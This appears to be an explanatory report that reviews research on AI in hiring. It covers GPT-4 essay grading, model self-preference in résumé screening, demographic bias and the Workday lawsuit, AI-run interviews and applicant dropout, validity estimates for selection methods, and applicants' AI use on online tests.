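GPT-4 turned away only 7% of applicants. If the human graders had also invited 93%, and the extra people had done as well as those they did invite, the share of applicants hired would have risen from 15% to about 23%. Leniency would then account for about three-quarters of the gap between the two procedures. Its actual contribution is probably smaller, because the people the graders rejected would presumably have done somewhat worse.

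Leniency did this organisation little harm. It assessed 1.8 candidates for each person hired through GPT-4 and 1.9 for each person hired through the human graders. It also leaves places empty when it can't find enough good candidates, so every additional successful candidate was useful. An employer with one vacancy and 250 applicants can't invite 93% of them, so it needs to know whether GPT-4 ranks applicants better than human graders do.

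The researchers therefore compared the applicants whom each procedure ranked highest. Of the human graders' top 50, 32% received offers, as did 33% of their top 10. About 35% of everyone the graders invited received an offer, so high grades from people were almost no help in predicting which of the invited applicants would succeed. Roughly 49% of GPT-4's top 50 and 71% of its top 10 received offers. This is the best evidence that GPT-4 graded the essays more accurately as well as more generously. The estimate is imprecise because each top-10 group contained only about 20 people, including ties, and the margin of error on the difference between the groups runs from 5 to 70 percentage points.

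GPT-4 may have done better partly because it was more consistent. Two people grading the same essay gave the same grade 44% of the time, while GPT-4 repeated its own grade about 80% of the time. A grade that depends on who reads the essay can't predict much. Consistency alone isn't enough, since a program that graded essays by length would give an essay the same grade every time. The human graders may also have been less careful because they knew that half the grades they gave without advice wouldn't count.

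### Why advice from GPT-4 did not help

The graders mostly ignored GPT-4's advice. When its grade differed from theirs, their final grade still differed from it 81% of the time. They were more willing to lower a grade than to raise one. They declined to adopt GPT-4's grade in 87% of cases where it was higher than their own, but in only 45% of cases where it was lower. Grading with advice also took 13–17% longer. Most of the benefit of GPT-4's grades disappeared once people had the final say, whereas the job test that Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied still improved hiring even though managers could overrule it.

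Applicants' use of AI was part of the reason. Pangram, the detector that did best in Jabarian and Imas's tests, classified 45% of the essays as AI-written. About 60% of applicants had submitted at least one such essay, and 32% had used AI for all six. These are unlikely to be false alarms, because Pangram flagged none of the essays from the previous year, before ChatGPT was released.

GPT-4 graded AI-written essays about 13% higher than other essays, and human graders graded them about 10% higher. The human graders halved that advantage as they read more applications, although the rubric didn't tell them to consider AI use. They also rejected GPT-4's advice 16% more often when the essay was AI-written. When GPT-4 gave reasons for its grade, which it did half the time, graders were more likely to follow its advice, but only on essays that people had written themselves.

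The graders' suspicion of AI-written applications seems to have been mistaken. When people graded alone, applicants who had used AI for the whole application received offers about as often as everyone else (20% compared with 21%). These applicants did slightly better than the others when GPT-4 graded alone (43% compared with 37%), and much worse only when people graded with GPT-4's advice (16% compared with 29%). Using AI was therefore no sign of weakness in this pool, and marking such essays down probably excluded some good candidates. However, the comparison rests on only 220 wholly AI-written applications, and applicants chose whether to use AI.

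The experiment shows only that GPT-4 could still find some useful information in the essays when most applicants had used AI. It had no comparison with the years before ChatGPT, when the essays may have been far more informative, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that AI makes applications less informative.

### What the Ghana results can support

The assessment day is a much better test than agreement with the original graders, because different people ran it and candidates had to perform tasks in person. But it's still part of the hiring process, and the researchers had no data on how well the fellows taught or how much their pupils learned. If the assessors overrate articulate people, a model that selects articulate writers will seem more accurate than it is.

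The number of hires was also small. If six of the 46 people hired through GPT-4 had turned down their offers, the difference from the human graders would no longer have been statistically clear, by a rough calculation from the unadjusted figures. It is credible that GPT-4 alone led to more hires at this organisation. Expecting a 73% improvement elsewhere would be risky, particularly where interviews are expensive, a limitation that Awuah and colleagues acknowledge.

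### Do AI models favour their own writing?

GPT-4's higher grades for AI-written essays raise the concern that an application may score well because of its source if employers screen with the same models that applicants write with. A model's tendency to rate its own text above equivalent text from elsewhere is called self-preference.

For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) collected 2,245 human-written résumés from before AI writing tools were common. Nine AI models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, based on the rest of it. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one, without seeing the rest of the résumé, and chose which was stronger.

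The researchers measure self-preference as the share of choices that went to the model's own summary minus the share that went to the human summary, so zero means no preference. After they adjusted for features such as length and tone, the five larger models scored between 67% and 82%. A score of 82% means that the model chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human summary about 9% of the time.

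Some of this preference may be for AI writing in general, or for better writing. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries more often than its own. Of the three models compared with each other, only DeepSeek-V3 clearly favoured its own summaries over those of both rivals after the adjustment, and it chose them just 56–58% of the time. Half of the human summaries had 50 words or fewer, and the shortest had three, so many of the AI versions may have been better. Xu and colleagues asked 18 people to judge the quality of some pairs. Three models still chose their own summaries over human ones that the judges preferred, but each judge saw only 30 pairs.

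To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated a contest in which human and AI versions of five people's résumés competed for four interview places. The versions written by the screening model were 23–60% more likely to win a place, depending on the occupation, with the widest gap in business jobs such as sales and accounting. No employer took part. The human and AI versions described the same five people, so they could differ only in the style of the summary.

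Xu and colleagues also tested two remedies. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text cut its self-preference from 82% to 61%. Having it vote with two small models that showed little self-preference cut the figure to 30%. But self-preference would have fallen by half, to 41%, even if the two small models had chosen at random. A panel can become less biased simply by choosing more at random, so an employer would need to check that the panel can still identify good candidates.

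### What happens when the screener can see the CV

In real screening, applicants also differ in experience, which may matter more than style. Pagan and colleagues tested this by having nine of their eleven letter-writing models score candidates from 1 to 10, using the CV alone, the letter alone, or both. When the models scored letters alone, those by the most favoured writing model scored 0.45 points above average. When they scored the letter and CV together, the largest advantage for any writing model was 0.12 points. The CVs of strong candidates scored 2.25 points higher than those of weaker ones.

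Models' preference for their own letters was more noticeable when the CV was visible, but still small. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own no extra points. A difference this small matters only for candidates near the cutoff.

Cover letters can still keep a few people from getting an interview. In the worst case described earlier, about two of every 25 strong candidates lost their places even though the screeners could see the CVs. That case required every strong candidate to use one of the worst-rated models and every weaker candidate to use one of the best. Adding letters also displaced about two in 25 when one model had written all of them, so the mismatch roughly doubled the normal amount of reshuffling. Candidates counted as "strong" if the screening model had ranked their CVs in the top half, so the experiment can't show whether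 the displaced candidates would have done the job better.

The cause of these preferences is more worrying than their size. When the screening models scored letters alone, similarity to the job advertisement raised scores by far the most. That similarity is close to tailoring, which stopped predicting good work on Freelancer.com once AI could produce it. An employer who tells a general AI model to pick the best letters may be rewarding a quality that human employers have learned to distrust.

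Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased of the nine screeners when given only letters and the least biased when also given the CV. An employer that wants to switch to a fairer model would therefore have to test the exact combination of model and documents it plans to use.

### Demographic bias

Screening tools can also treat people differently because of race, sex, age or disability. Pagan and colleagues summarise research showing that AI models searching through résumés still favour names associated with white people and with women, and that Black men's names fare worst. They also cite evidence that reductions in race and gender bias haven't extended to bias based on applicants' educational background. Their own experiment doesn't add to this evidence because every candidate had the same gender-neutral name.

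An application can still reveal personal details after the name is removed. A graduation year suggests age, and a gap in employment may reflect an illness. The Ghanaian graders saw when each applicant had graduated, though not their names.

Human recruiters may be more biased than software that is itself biased. In a field experiment with recorded interviews, recruiters' assessments showed several cognitive biases that the AI's assessments did not (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026, *A Brave New World of Hiring*). Research offers employers little help in choosing a tool that is both more accurate and fairer. None of the 40 works that Zhao and Wei examined tested usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together.

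Larger applicant pools make a small bias more harmful because a smaller share of applicants can be accepted. Suppose two groups are equally able, but a tool scores one a tenth of a standard deviation lower on average. A cutoff that admits half of the favoured group admits 46% of the other, which is 92% of the favoured group's rate. A cutoff that admits only 1% of the favoured group admits 0.76% of the other, or 76% of the rate. US regulators have long used four-fifths as a rough threshold for suspecting discrimination, so the same tool could fall below it only when the pool is large. The same calculation applies to an advantage from using the right AI model.

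### What the law says about screening tools

In the United States, an employer can break discrimination law unintentionally by using a method that disproportionately excludes a protected group and that the employer can't justify by the needs of the job. The main test of how this applies to AI screening is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's recommendation software disadvantaged applicants because of race, age and disability. Workday was never his prospective employer, but he claims that a software supplier can be liable as an agent of the employers that use its product (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). In July 2024 the court allowed the case to proceed on that theory.

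In May 2025 the judge let applicants aged 40 and over join a nationwide age discrimination claim, although Mobley had to meet only a low standard of proof at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 the judge let two more sets of claims proceed: claims under California law, and a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. Workday says its tools consider only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

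On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group of applicants suing over age discrimination and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday says those classes could include millions of applicants. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

Workday's filings show how difficult that would be to prove. The features at issue compare résumés with job postings, rate how well an application fits, and suggest past applicants to recruiters. Each employer decides whether and how to use them. The company argues there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined the age claim. The plaintiffs' expert couldn't analyse age because the data Workday provided didn't include it.

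Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence whether or not employers used the features. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because when an employer rejects 99% of applicants, most people will be rejected with or without biased software. Detecting bias requires comparing selection rates across whole groups.

Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

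The European Union instead regulates the tools in advance. Its AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk, so it must pass a compliance assessment. The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

Discrimination law offers little protection to applicants rejected because of which chatbot they used, since the users of a particular AI model aren't a protected group. Pagan and colleagues note that guidance on the AI Act doesn't yet address this problem, though they think the Act's assessments could include a test for it. Employers could already test for it by screening the same candidates with letters from several models and checking whether the shortlist changes.

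## Do interviews conducted by AI restore the lost information?

In an interview, an employer can ask questions the applicant didn't choose and follow up on vague answers. Employers have always limited the number of interviews because each one takes staff time. Half an hour with each of 250 applicants would keep a recruiter busy for 125 hours, more than three working weeks. If an AI system asks the questions, the employer can offer everyone an interview at little cost, though each applicant still has to spend the half-hour.

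An AI interview may provide evidence of ability that a résumé no longer does, and an applicant's willingness to sit through it may indicate interest. But requiring the interview can also drive away people the employer would have wanted to hire.

### An AI in place of a recruiter

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports the largest experiment on AI interviews, which covered 70,884 applications for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The experiment ran from March to June 2025 at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits call-centre staff for large American and European companies. An earlier version of the paper (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) gives most of the details.

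The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 eligible applicants to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a recruiter, and let another 13,396 choose. The AI and the recruiters followed the same guide, which listed up to 14 topics, from commuting to career goals, and both could adapt their follow-up questions. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and the results of a half-hour test of English and reasoning.

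| Share of all applicants who | Interviewed by a recruiter | Interviewed by AI | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Were still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

The 2026 version adds that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. The firm's recruiters had expected worse results, with nearly half of those surveyed predicting that AI interviews would lower retention and only 13% predicting that they would raise it.

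The AI group had more people still in the job after a month because more of them had received offers and started work. Among those who started, 82% stayed for a month in both groups, calculated from the published counts.

As in the 2021 experiment with the writing tool, the extra hires could be weaker than the rest without noticeably changing these averages. About 15% of the people who started after an AI interview would not have joined the firm if recruiters had done the interviewing. If only 72% of these extra hires had stayed for a month, the one-month retention rate for everyone who started after an AI interview would have fallen by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

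A few weaker hires wouldn't matter much to PSG, because its clients always need more staff and its recruiters accept anyone above a certain standard. But as with the teaching fellowships in Ghana, the result may not apply to an employer that has one vacancy and needs to know which candidate is best.

### Better information or more patience?

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gains to "controlled variance", meaning that the AI's interviews are more consistent than recruiters' but still respond to each applicant. The 131 recruiters each departed from the guide in their own way, so an applicant's result depended partly on who asked the questions, much as the grades of the Ghanaian essays depended on who read them.

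The transcripts support part of this account. Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. Applicants also had longer exchanges with the AI. In the interviews recruiters conducted themselves, longer exchanges and richer vocabulary were associated with job offers. This shows that the AI drew out more of what recruiters like to hear, but not that these features predict good work.

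Some of the extra offers may also have gone to people whose interviews a busy recruiter would have ended early. Recruiters cut short about 25% of their interviews because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the office, while the AI did so in about 7%.

Recruiters also relied less on the AI's interviews, which is odd if those interviews were more informative. At PSG's walk-in centres, an interview score one standard deviation higher increased the chance of an offer by 9.1 percentage points when the recruiter conducted the interview, but by only 4.4 points when the AI did. After AI interviews, recruiters gave more weight to the English test instead. They may have distrusted the AI, or learned less from a recording than from talking to someone. The experiment is convincing evidence that an AI can replace a recruiter in this kind of interview without harming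 hiring, but it is much less clear why the AI did slightly better.

About 7% of the AI's interviews had technical failures, and another 5% ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, so the firm saved less staff time than the number of automated calls suggests.

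Applicants who spoke to the AI found the conversation less natural, but fewer of them reported gender discrimination (3.3%, compared with 6.0% of those who spoke to a recruiter). However, only 14% of the people who received the survey completed it, and the 6.0% represents about 20 people.

Zhao and Wei point out that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Jabarian, who took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study, says in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that today's voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. PSG did little screening on paper and interviewed almost everyone who applied, with or without AI. The experiment therefore compares AI interviewers with human ones, and can't show what an employer would gain by adding AI interviews to a process that depends on résumés.

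### What an AI interview adds to a résumé

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) measured that gain in two experiments at micro1, an online recruitment platform. The platform's AI system interviews candidates for 30 to 40 minutes and gives those applying for technical jobs a short coding task. Recruiters then receive a report rating the candidate on each required skill, on a four-point scale from "not familiar" to "senior".

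In the first experiment, all 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly divided them between two groups of recruiters. One group saw only the résumé and a score for how well its keywords matched the job, while the other also saw the AI's report. A hiring manager then interviewed the 140 shortlisted applicants without knowing which group had chosen them.

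Of the finalists chosen from résumés alone, 29% passed. The pass rate was 17.5 percentage points higher for finalists chosen with the help of the report. The standard error was 8.5 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points.

The second experiment tested the whole process on 34,493 applicants for one junior software engineer job. The researchers randomly invited about three-quarters of them to an AI interview and sent the rest straight to a recruiter. Each group supplied 35 finalists. The hiring manager passed 12 of those chosen from résumés and 19 of those chosen after AI interviews, a difference of 20 percentage points with a standard error of 11.8.

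A difference of seven people could be due to chance, and plausible effects range from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 43. Recruiters in the AI group also had nearly three times as many applicants. In one of the researchers' simulations, the larger pool alone raised the pass rate by 4.5 points. Aka and colleagues estimate larger gains of 29 and 26 points in the two experiments after adjusting for differences between the finalists' résumés and backgrounds.

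The shortlists from the first experiment show how the report helped. Résumé scores could not separate the best applicants because so many were close to the maximum of 96.5. Finalists chosen from résumés alone had an average score of 92, but the AI had rated only 23% of them at least mid-level in every skill it tested. Recruiters who saw the report chose finalists whose résumé scores were about 6 points lower, but roughly 48% of these finalists met that standard.

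Applicants can list any skill on a résumé whether or not they have it, so the list is weak evidence of what they can do. Of the applicants who completed the AI interview in the second experiment, 21% had listed at least one required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. For 7.5%, this was true of all three required skills. An outside software developer who read 60 of the transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about whether the candidate had shown any skill, and was harsher wherever they disagreed. This is good evidence that the AI graded the answers correctly, though some capable programmers may interview badly.

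Aka and colleagues also used micro1's past records to find where the reports help most. They trained one model to predict from résumé scores and other background information who would pass the final interview, and a second model that also used the AI's ratings. They measured how often each model ranked a randomly chosen person who passed above a randomly chosen person who failed, where 50% is no better than guessing. Adding the AI's ratings raised this figure from 62% to 79% for junior jobs and from 78% to 86% for other jobs.

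AI interviews seem most useful for beginners. Like newcomers on Freelancer.com, beginners have no track record to show when employers stop trusting written applications. Both experiments concerned junior technical jobs, so the researchers regard their results as the upper end of what an AI interview can achieve.

Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1. The study has no data on job performance, so it shows only that AI reports help recruiters find people whom a hiring manager will like. It also can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the coding task, because the AI report draws on both. An employer might get much of the same benefit from a coding test alone.

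### Can an AI also judge the interview?

At PSG and micro1, people made the decisions. Avery and colleagues studied recorded interviews, in which applicants answer fixed questions without a human or AI interviewer. Four professional recruiters and a widely used AI tool scored the same interviews, with 1,019 candidates in the main sample. The researchers looked up the candidates on LinkedIn about a year later.

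Candidates whom the AI scored one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. These figures correspond to low correlations, about 0.14 and 0.08, and the difference between them is only borderline significant when both scores are used together to predict the outcome. Finding a job also doesn't show that a candidate does it well, although employers elsewhere presumably had good reason to hire these people.

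The recruiters seem to have made up their minds early. Their scores for the first of five questions correlated above 0.80 with their scores for each later question, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI. Adding the later answers barely improved the recruiters' predictions of who would find a job, but steadily improved the AI's.

### Who refuses to take part?

AI interviews provide this information only about people who complete them, and in both experiments at micro1, about 75% of invited applicants did not. Recruiters in the second experiment could still choose people who had dropped out, but they ignored them.

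Some of these applicants would have dropped out even without an interview. To measure how many, Avery and colleagues advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and randomly assigned the 3,296 applicants to different next steps. Of those who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so. Of those asked to join a live video call with an interviewer, 68% took part, though this group contained only 94 people. Of those asked to record their answers alone, 40% finished.

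The recorded interview therefore lowered the continuation rate by 45 percentage points, or 53%. Dislike of AI was not the main reason, since applicants who knew an AI would score their answers completed the interview only 3 points less often than those who expected a human evaluator, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking for video rather than audio made twice as much difference.

Women were less likely than men to complete the recorded interview, by 5 percentage points, although the two sexes were about equally likely to continue when they only had to click a link. But women ranked higher in the AI's scores than in the recruiters'. Men made up 48% of the AI's top quarter, compared with 63% of the recruiters'. An employer that looked only at the AI's shortlist could miss that the interview had already discouraged some women.

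In Avery's experiment, the employer lost about half of its applicants to the recorded interview, and about the same share of its best ones. Continuation fell by 45 points overall, by 47 points among applicants with the top 10% of CV scores, by 53 points among the most experienced 10%, and by 38 points among those who held leadership jobs. Aka and colleagues describe the losses as concentrated among the most qualified applicants, but these figures don't support that.

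Even when dropping out is unrelated to quality, it hurts the employer by leaving fewer people to choose from. Suppose 400 people apply and 300 drop out at random. The expected best score falls from 2.97 standard deviations above the mean to 2.51, a drop of about 15%. The employer still makes a better hire on average if the interview raises the validity of its selection method from 0.30 to more than about 0.36. An interview could easily do that, but only if it adds information that the résumé doesn't contain.

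### When does dropping out show a lack of interest?

If applicants who drop out of AI interviews didn't much want the job, the interviews restore some of the information about applicants' interest that was lost when applications became easy to write. Someone can send 100 applications in an afternoon, but completing a 40-minute interview for each would take about 67 hours. Finishing an interview is therefore evidence that the applicant chose this job over others, as long as they have to attend themselves and can't have a chatbot answer for them.

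Whether the right people finish the interview depends on what they stand to gain. An applicant has reason to continue if the chance of getting the job, multiplied by how much better the job is than the alternatives, is worth more than the time the interview takes. Suppose that time is worth $30 to everyone, and the job would make any applicant $1,000 better off. An able applicant with a 4% chance of getting the job expects to gain $40 and continues, while a less able one with a 1% chance expects to gain $10 and drops out. Finishing the interview then distinguishes able applicants from less able ones, as a signal does in Spence's model.

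Now suppose the able applicant has other offers and would gain only $500 from getting the job, while the less able one is out of work and would gain $4,000. Their expected gains are $20 and $40, so the able applicant drops out and the less able one stays. The same interview can therefore improve the applicant pool for a sought-after job but worsen it for an ordinary one.

Some evidence from micro1 suggests that dropouts were less interested in changing jobs. Five months after the second experiment, 16% of those who had dropped out reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 22% of those who had finished the interview. Among those who had finished but failed, the figure was 21%. If most dropouts had left because other employers wanted them, they should have reported new jobs more often than those who finished. Aka and colleagues conclude that finishing the interview reflects how hard someone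 is looking for work.

But an employer may not want to select for that. A capable engineer who is fairly content in their job will search less hard than someone who is unemployed, and may be just as good at the work. Experience, education, gender and résumé score together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Once the researchers accounted for these, an applicant's predicted chance of passing the interview made no clear difference to whether they dropped out. Dropping out may reflect an applicant's interest in the job, but in this case it was almost unrelated to their skill.

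An invitation to an AI interview is weaker evidence that the applicant has a real chance, because the interview costs the employer little. A recruiter who sets aside half an hour for a live interview has probably already rejected many other applicants, whereas an employer can send invitations to recorded interviews at almost no cost. Avery and colleagues showed 606 people with suitable skills one of the two invitations. Those who saw the recorded version guessed that the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% for a live call. They also rated the process as less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 rather than 7.8.

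Both beliefs were associated with less willingness to take part. When the researchers told participants that 75% rather than 3% of applicants had been invited, their stated likelihood of completing the interview fell from 8.5 to 6.5 out of 10. An employer that interviews only a quarter of its applicants, and tells them so, might therefore lose fewer good candidates than one that invites everybody.

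### Who pays for the new information?

About 6,400 people completed micro1's interview for the junior engineering job, and 35 of them, or roughly one in 180, reached the hiring manager. The researchers estimate that these applicants spent 4,170 hours on their interviews, or about 120 hours for every finalist.

Aka and colleagues estimate that recruiters needed 82 hours to fill the available places instead of 160, because more of the finalists passed. By that estimate, applicants spent about 53 hours for each hour that recruiters saved. The recruiters' saved time was worth about $4,300 in wages, which alone would cover the applicants' time only if that time were worth less than about $1 an hour.

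Better matches could make up for some of the time applicants spend on interviews, since a strong applicant with a weak résumé gains a chance of a job. But the employer decides whether to require the interview and doesn't pay for applicants' time, so it has little reason to consider whether the better matches justify that time. This is the same kind of externality as congestion, except that employers impose it. It grows as more employers adopt AI interviews, because a job seeker has to do a separate interview for each one.

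### Letting applicants choose

Employers could let applicants decide who interviews them, which might reduce the number who leave. When PSG offered a choice, 78% of applicants who answered chose the AI, probably in part because it could interview them immediately. The way PSG asked may also have mattered. In the remote part of the experiment, the AI called applicants who didn't reply to the invitation and explained how it worked before asking whom they preferred.

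Applicants' choice of interviewer gave a little information about their ability. Those who chose the AI scored 3.14 out of 6 on the English test and 47.5 out of 100 on the reasoning test, compared with 3.37 and 49.8 for those who chose a recruiter. Jabarian has also written a paper with Pëllumb Reshidi, *Choice as Signal*, on designing the use of AI in screening.

An employer that already has the test scores would learn little more about ability from an applicant's choice of interviewer. If it openly favoured applicants who asked for a recruiter, weaker applicants would ask for one too, unless asking was a greater burden for them than for stronger applicants. At PSG, asking for a recruiter may have been a mistake, since applicants the researchers randomly assigned to the AI received 12% more offers.

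## Do work samples, tests and live interviews still predict performance when candidates can use AI?

The AI interviews at micro1 included a coding task, and some of their benefit may have come from seeing candidates do a small piece of the job. Psychologists call such a test a work sample. Employers also use interviews and tests of job knowledge or general reasoning. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same job-related questions and is scored on the same scale, while in an unstructured one the interviewer asks whatever seems useful. Researchers have studied how well these methods predict job performance for decades, mostly in people who had no AI.

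### What the research found before AI

Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 summary used to be the standard reference. In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the evidence in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* and lowered most of the estimates. Their 2023 follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compares the old and new estimates and shows how much validity varies between workplaces.

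| Method | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) | Validity exceeded in about nine settings out of ten | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | Newer studies, smaller statistical correction |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | Newer studies, no correction for range restriction |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | Newer studies |
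| Cognitive test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | Smaller statistical correction |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | Smaller statistical correction |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | The older figure answered a different question |

The best of 20 candidates scores, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by each method's validity, as before, gives the hire's expected job performance. It is 0.78 standard deviations above the average candidate's with a structured interview, 0.62 with a work sample, 0.35 with an unstructured interview and 0.13 if the employer picks the most experienced candidate.

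Work samples predict performance less well than structured interviews on average, but their validity varies a little less between settings. Work samples and job-knowledge tests both require candidates to know something about the work already, so they suit an experienced electrician better than a school leaver who will learn on the job.

### Why the newer figures are lower

An employer can compare test scores with performance only for the people it hired, and they are not typical applicants. Suppose a test has a validity of 0.50 among all applicants, and the employer hires the top-scoring half. The spread of scores is 40% narrower among those hired than among applicants, and the correlation between score and performance is only 0.33. Psychologists call this range restriction and have a formula that corrects the 0.33 back to 0.50.

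The formula is sound, but it needs an accurate figure for how much hiring narrowed the spread of test scores. About 80% of validity studies test current employees, whom the employer had chosen in some other way. If the employer hired the better half of interviewees, and interview scores correlate 0.50 with test scores, the spread of test scores narrows by only about 8%. A correlation of 0.30 between test scores and job performance in such a study should be corrected to roughly 0.32. The correction from the first example would raise it to 0.46, which is too high.

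Earlier summaries often calculated the average correction from the minority of studies with applicant data and applied it to all of them. Sackett and colleagues, who admit they used and taught the same methods, now leave out the correction when they lack the information to make it properly.

This accounts for most of the fall in the figures for cognitive tests and unstructured interviews, but not for the fall in the other figures. Sackett and colleagues took the work-sample figure from a 2005 review of 54 studies, while Schmidt and Hunter used a review from 1974. The old figure for experience measured whether people who had been in their current job longer did it better, while the new one measures whether experience at the time of applying predicts later performance, which is what an employer reading a résumé wants to know.

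Both lists also correct for error in supervisors' performance ratings. Without that correction, the correlation with performance is 0.26 for work samples and 0.24 for cognitive tests, which is closer to what an employer would find in its own records.

### The dispute over the new estimates

Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the new ranking flawed and misleading. They mainly object that it compares corrected figures with uncorrected ones, so a gap between two methods may only reflect the correction. They also object to ranking interviews against cognitive ability at all, because an interview is a method of measurement and cognitive ability is one of the things it can measure.

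The first objection matters only if range restriction among current employees is large. Sackett and colleagues had checked its effect by assuming that every employer had hired the top 5% using a method that correlates 0.50 with the test. Their estimates rose by 0.02 on average and by 0.04 at most, too little to restore the old figures. Their critics think restriction is often more severe than that. In a reply, *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) say that most of the other complaints are unrelated to the decision to leave corrections out. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) have since continued the argument in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

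Cognitive tests may also have become less predictive over time. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, compared 649 validity figures from four periods. At the extremes, the older corrected figures imply a validity of 0.65, with scores explaining 42.3% of the variation in performance, and the recent ones imply 0.16, or 2.6% of the variation. They attribute the fall to education, because employers that require a degree have already filtered applicants for much of what the test measures, so the remaining applicants have similar scores. The 2023 follow-up by Sackett's group also lists a newer validity estimate of 0.23 for cognitive tests.

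The difference between the old and new validity figures matters less to an employer that combines several methods. Averaged over every combination of up to five common methods, validity is 0.47 with the new figures and 0.51 with the old. It would still be unwise to buy a cognitive test today based on the 0.51.

Neither side can say much about AI, because the data are too old. The review behind the job-knowledge figure dates from 1993, and the newer of the two interview reviews dates from 2014. Most people in these studies were also already employed and had little to gain by cheating on a test taken for research, so the estimates describe honest answers. No published study appears to have measured how well candidates who used AI in a test later did the job.

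### Unsupervised online tests

An unsupervised test taken at home now measures a mixture of candidates' ability, their access to AI and their willingness to break the rules. Louis Hickman, a psychologist at Virginia Tech, tried OpenAI's o1 model on commercial tests for graduate-level jobs. Earlier models had done well on verbal and personality tests but often badly on quantitative ones, so employers could still rely on those. o1 did so much better that Hickman concluded few, if any, unsupervised tests would stay safe, according to Virginia Tech's *The days of unproctored testing may be over* (2025). Models have improved a great deal since. *You Are Rejected!* (2025), a study in which AI models answered a hiring questionnaire, notes that such models can already solve most coding tests too.

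In *Testing After ChatGPT*, however, Dabdoub and Pool examined large archives of real applicants' scores on two cognitive tests and one personality test, and found that changes after ChatGPT's release were close to zero and went in both directions. This is compatible with Hickman's finding, because Hickman measured what a model can do rather than what applicants did with it.

However, the change in the average score is a poor measure of the harm, because employers choose from the top. Suppose 300 people take a test, the top 20 advance, and AI raises a user's score by one standard deviation. If 3% of applicants use it, the average rises by 0.03 standard deviations, too little for an employer to notice, but those nine people take about three of the 20 places. If 19% use it, the average rises by 0.19 standard deviations and they take about 12 places, eight more than their share. Most of the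 people who advance then do so partly because of AI, even though the average has changed less than it might between one recruiting season and the next.

### How many candidates use AI without permission?

The 3% and 19% come from applicants' own reports. *Candidate Generative AI Use in Pre‐Hire Employment Assessments* (2026) reports that fewer than 3% of 5,675 applicants surveyed in the third quarter of 2024 said they had used generative AI on a standard test. In Recruiting News Network's *Why the Entire Selection Process is Losing Its Signal* (2026), the researchers put the share at nearly 19% a year later. The size of that increase is uncertain because the study's abstract gives "up to 19%" for a broader measure in 2024, which combined AI with tools such as search engines.

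Applicants have a reason to under-report their AI use, which also makes the study's most encouraging result harder to interpret. Warning people about the consequences reduced reported use, but the warning may have stopped some people from using AI and others from admitting it.

Applicants who said they had used AI did not score systematically higher or lower on potential job fit. Perhaps AI didn't help them, or perhaps weaker applicants used it and caught up with the rest, in which case the test no longer identified the stronger applicants. Fit scores can't distinguish these explanations, but data on job performance could.

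Isherwood's *Early careers recruitment in 2025* (2025) cites another survey, in which one in ten students in Britain said they had used AI in online tests or during interviews. The Institute of Student Employers, which Isherwood jointly heads, ran its own survey of 155 employers. Only 15% said they had never suspected or identified cheating in assessments, down from 22% a year earlier, and the share that often encountered it rose from 7% to 15%. Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026) reports that 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed some kind of misconduct by October 2026.

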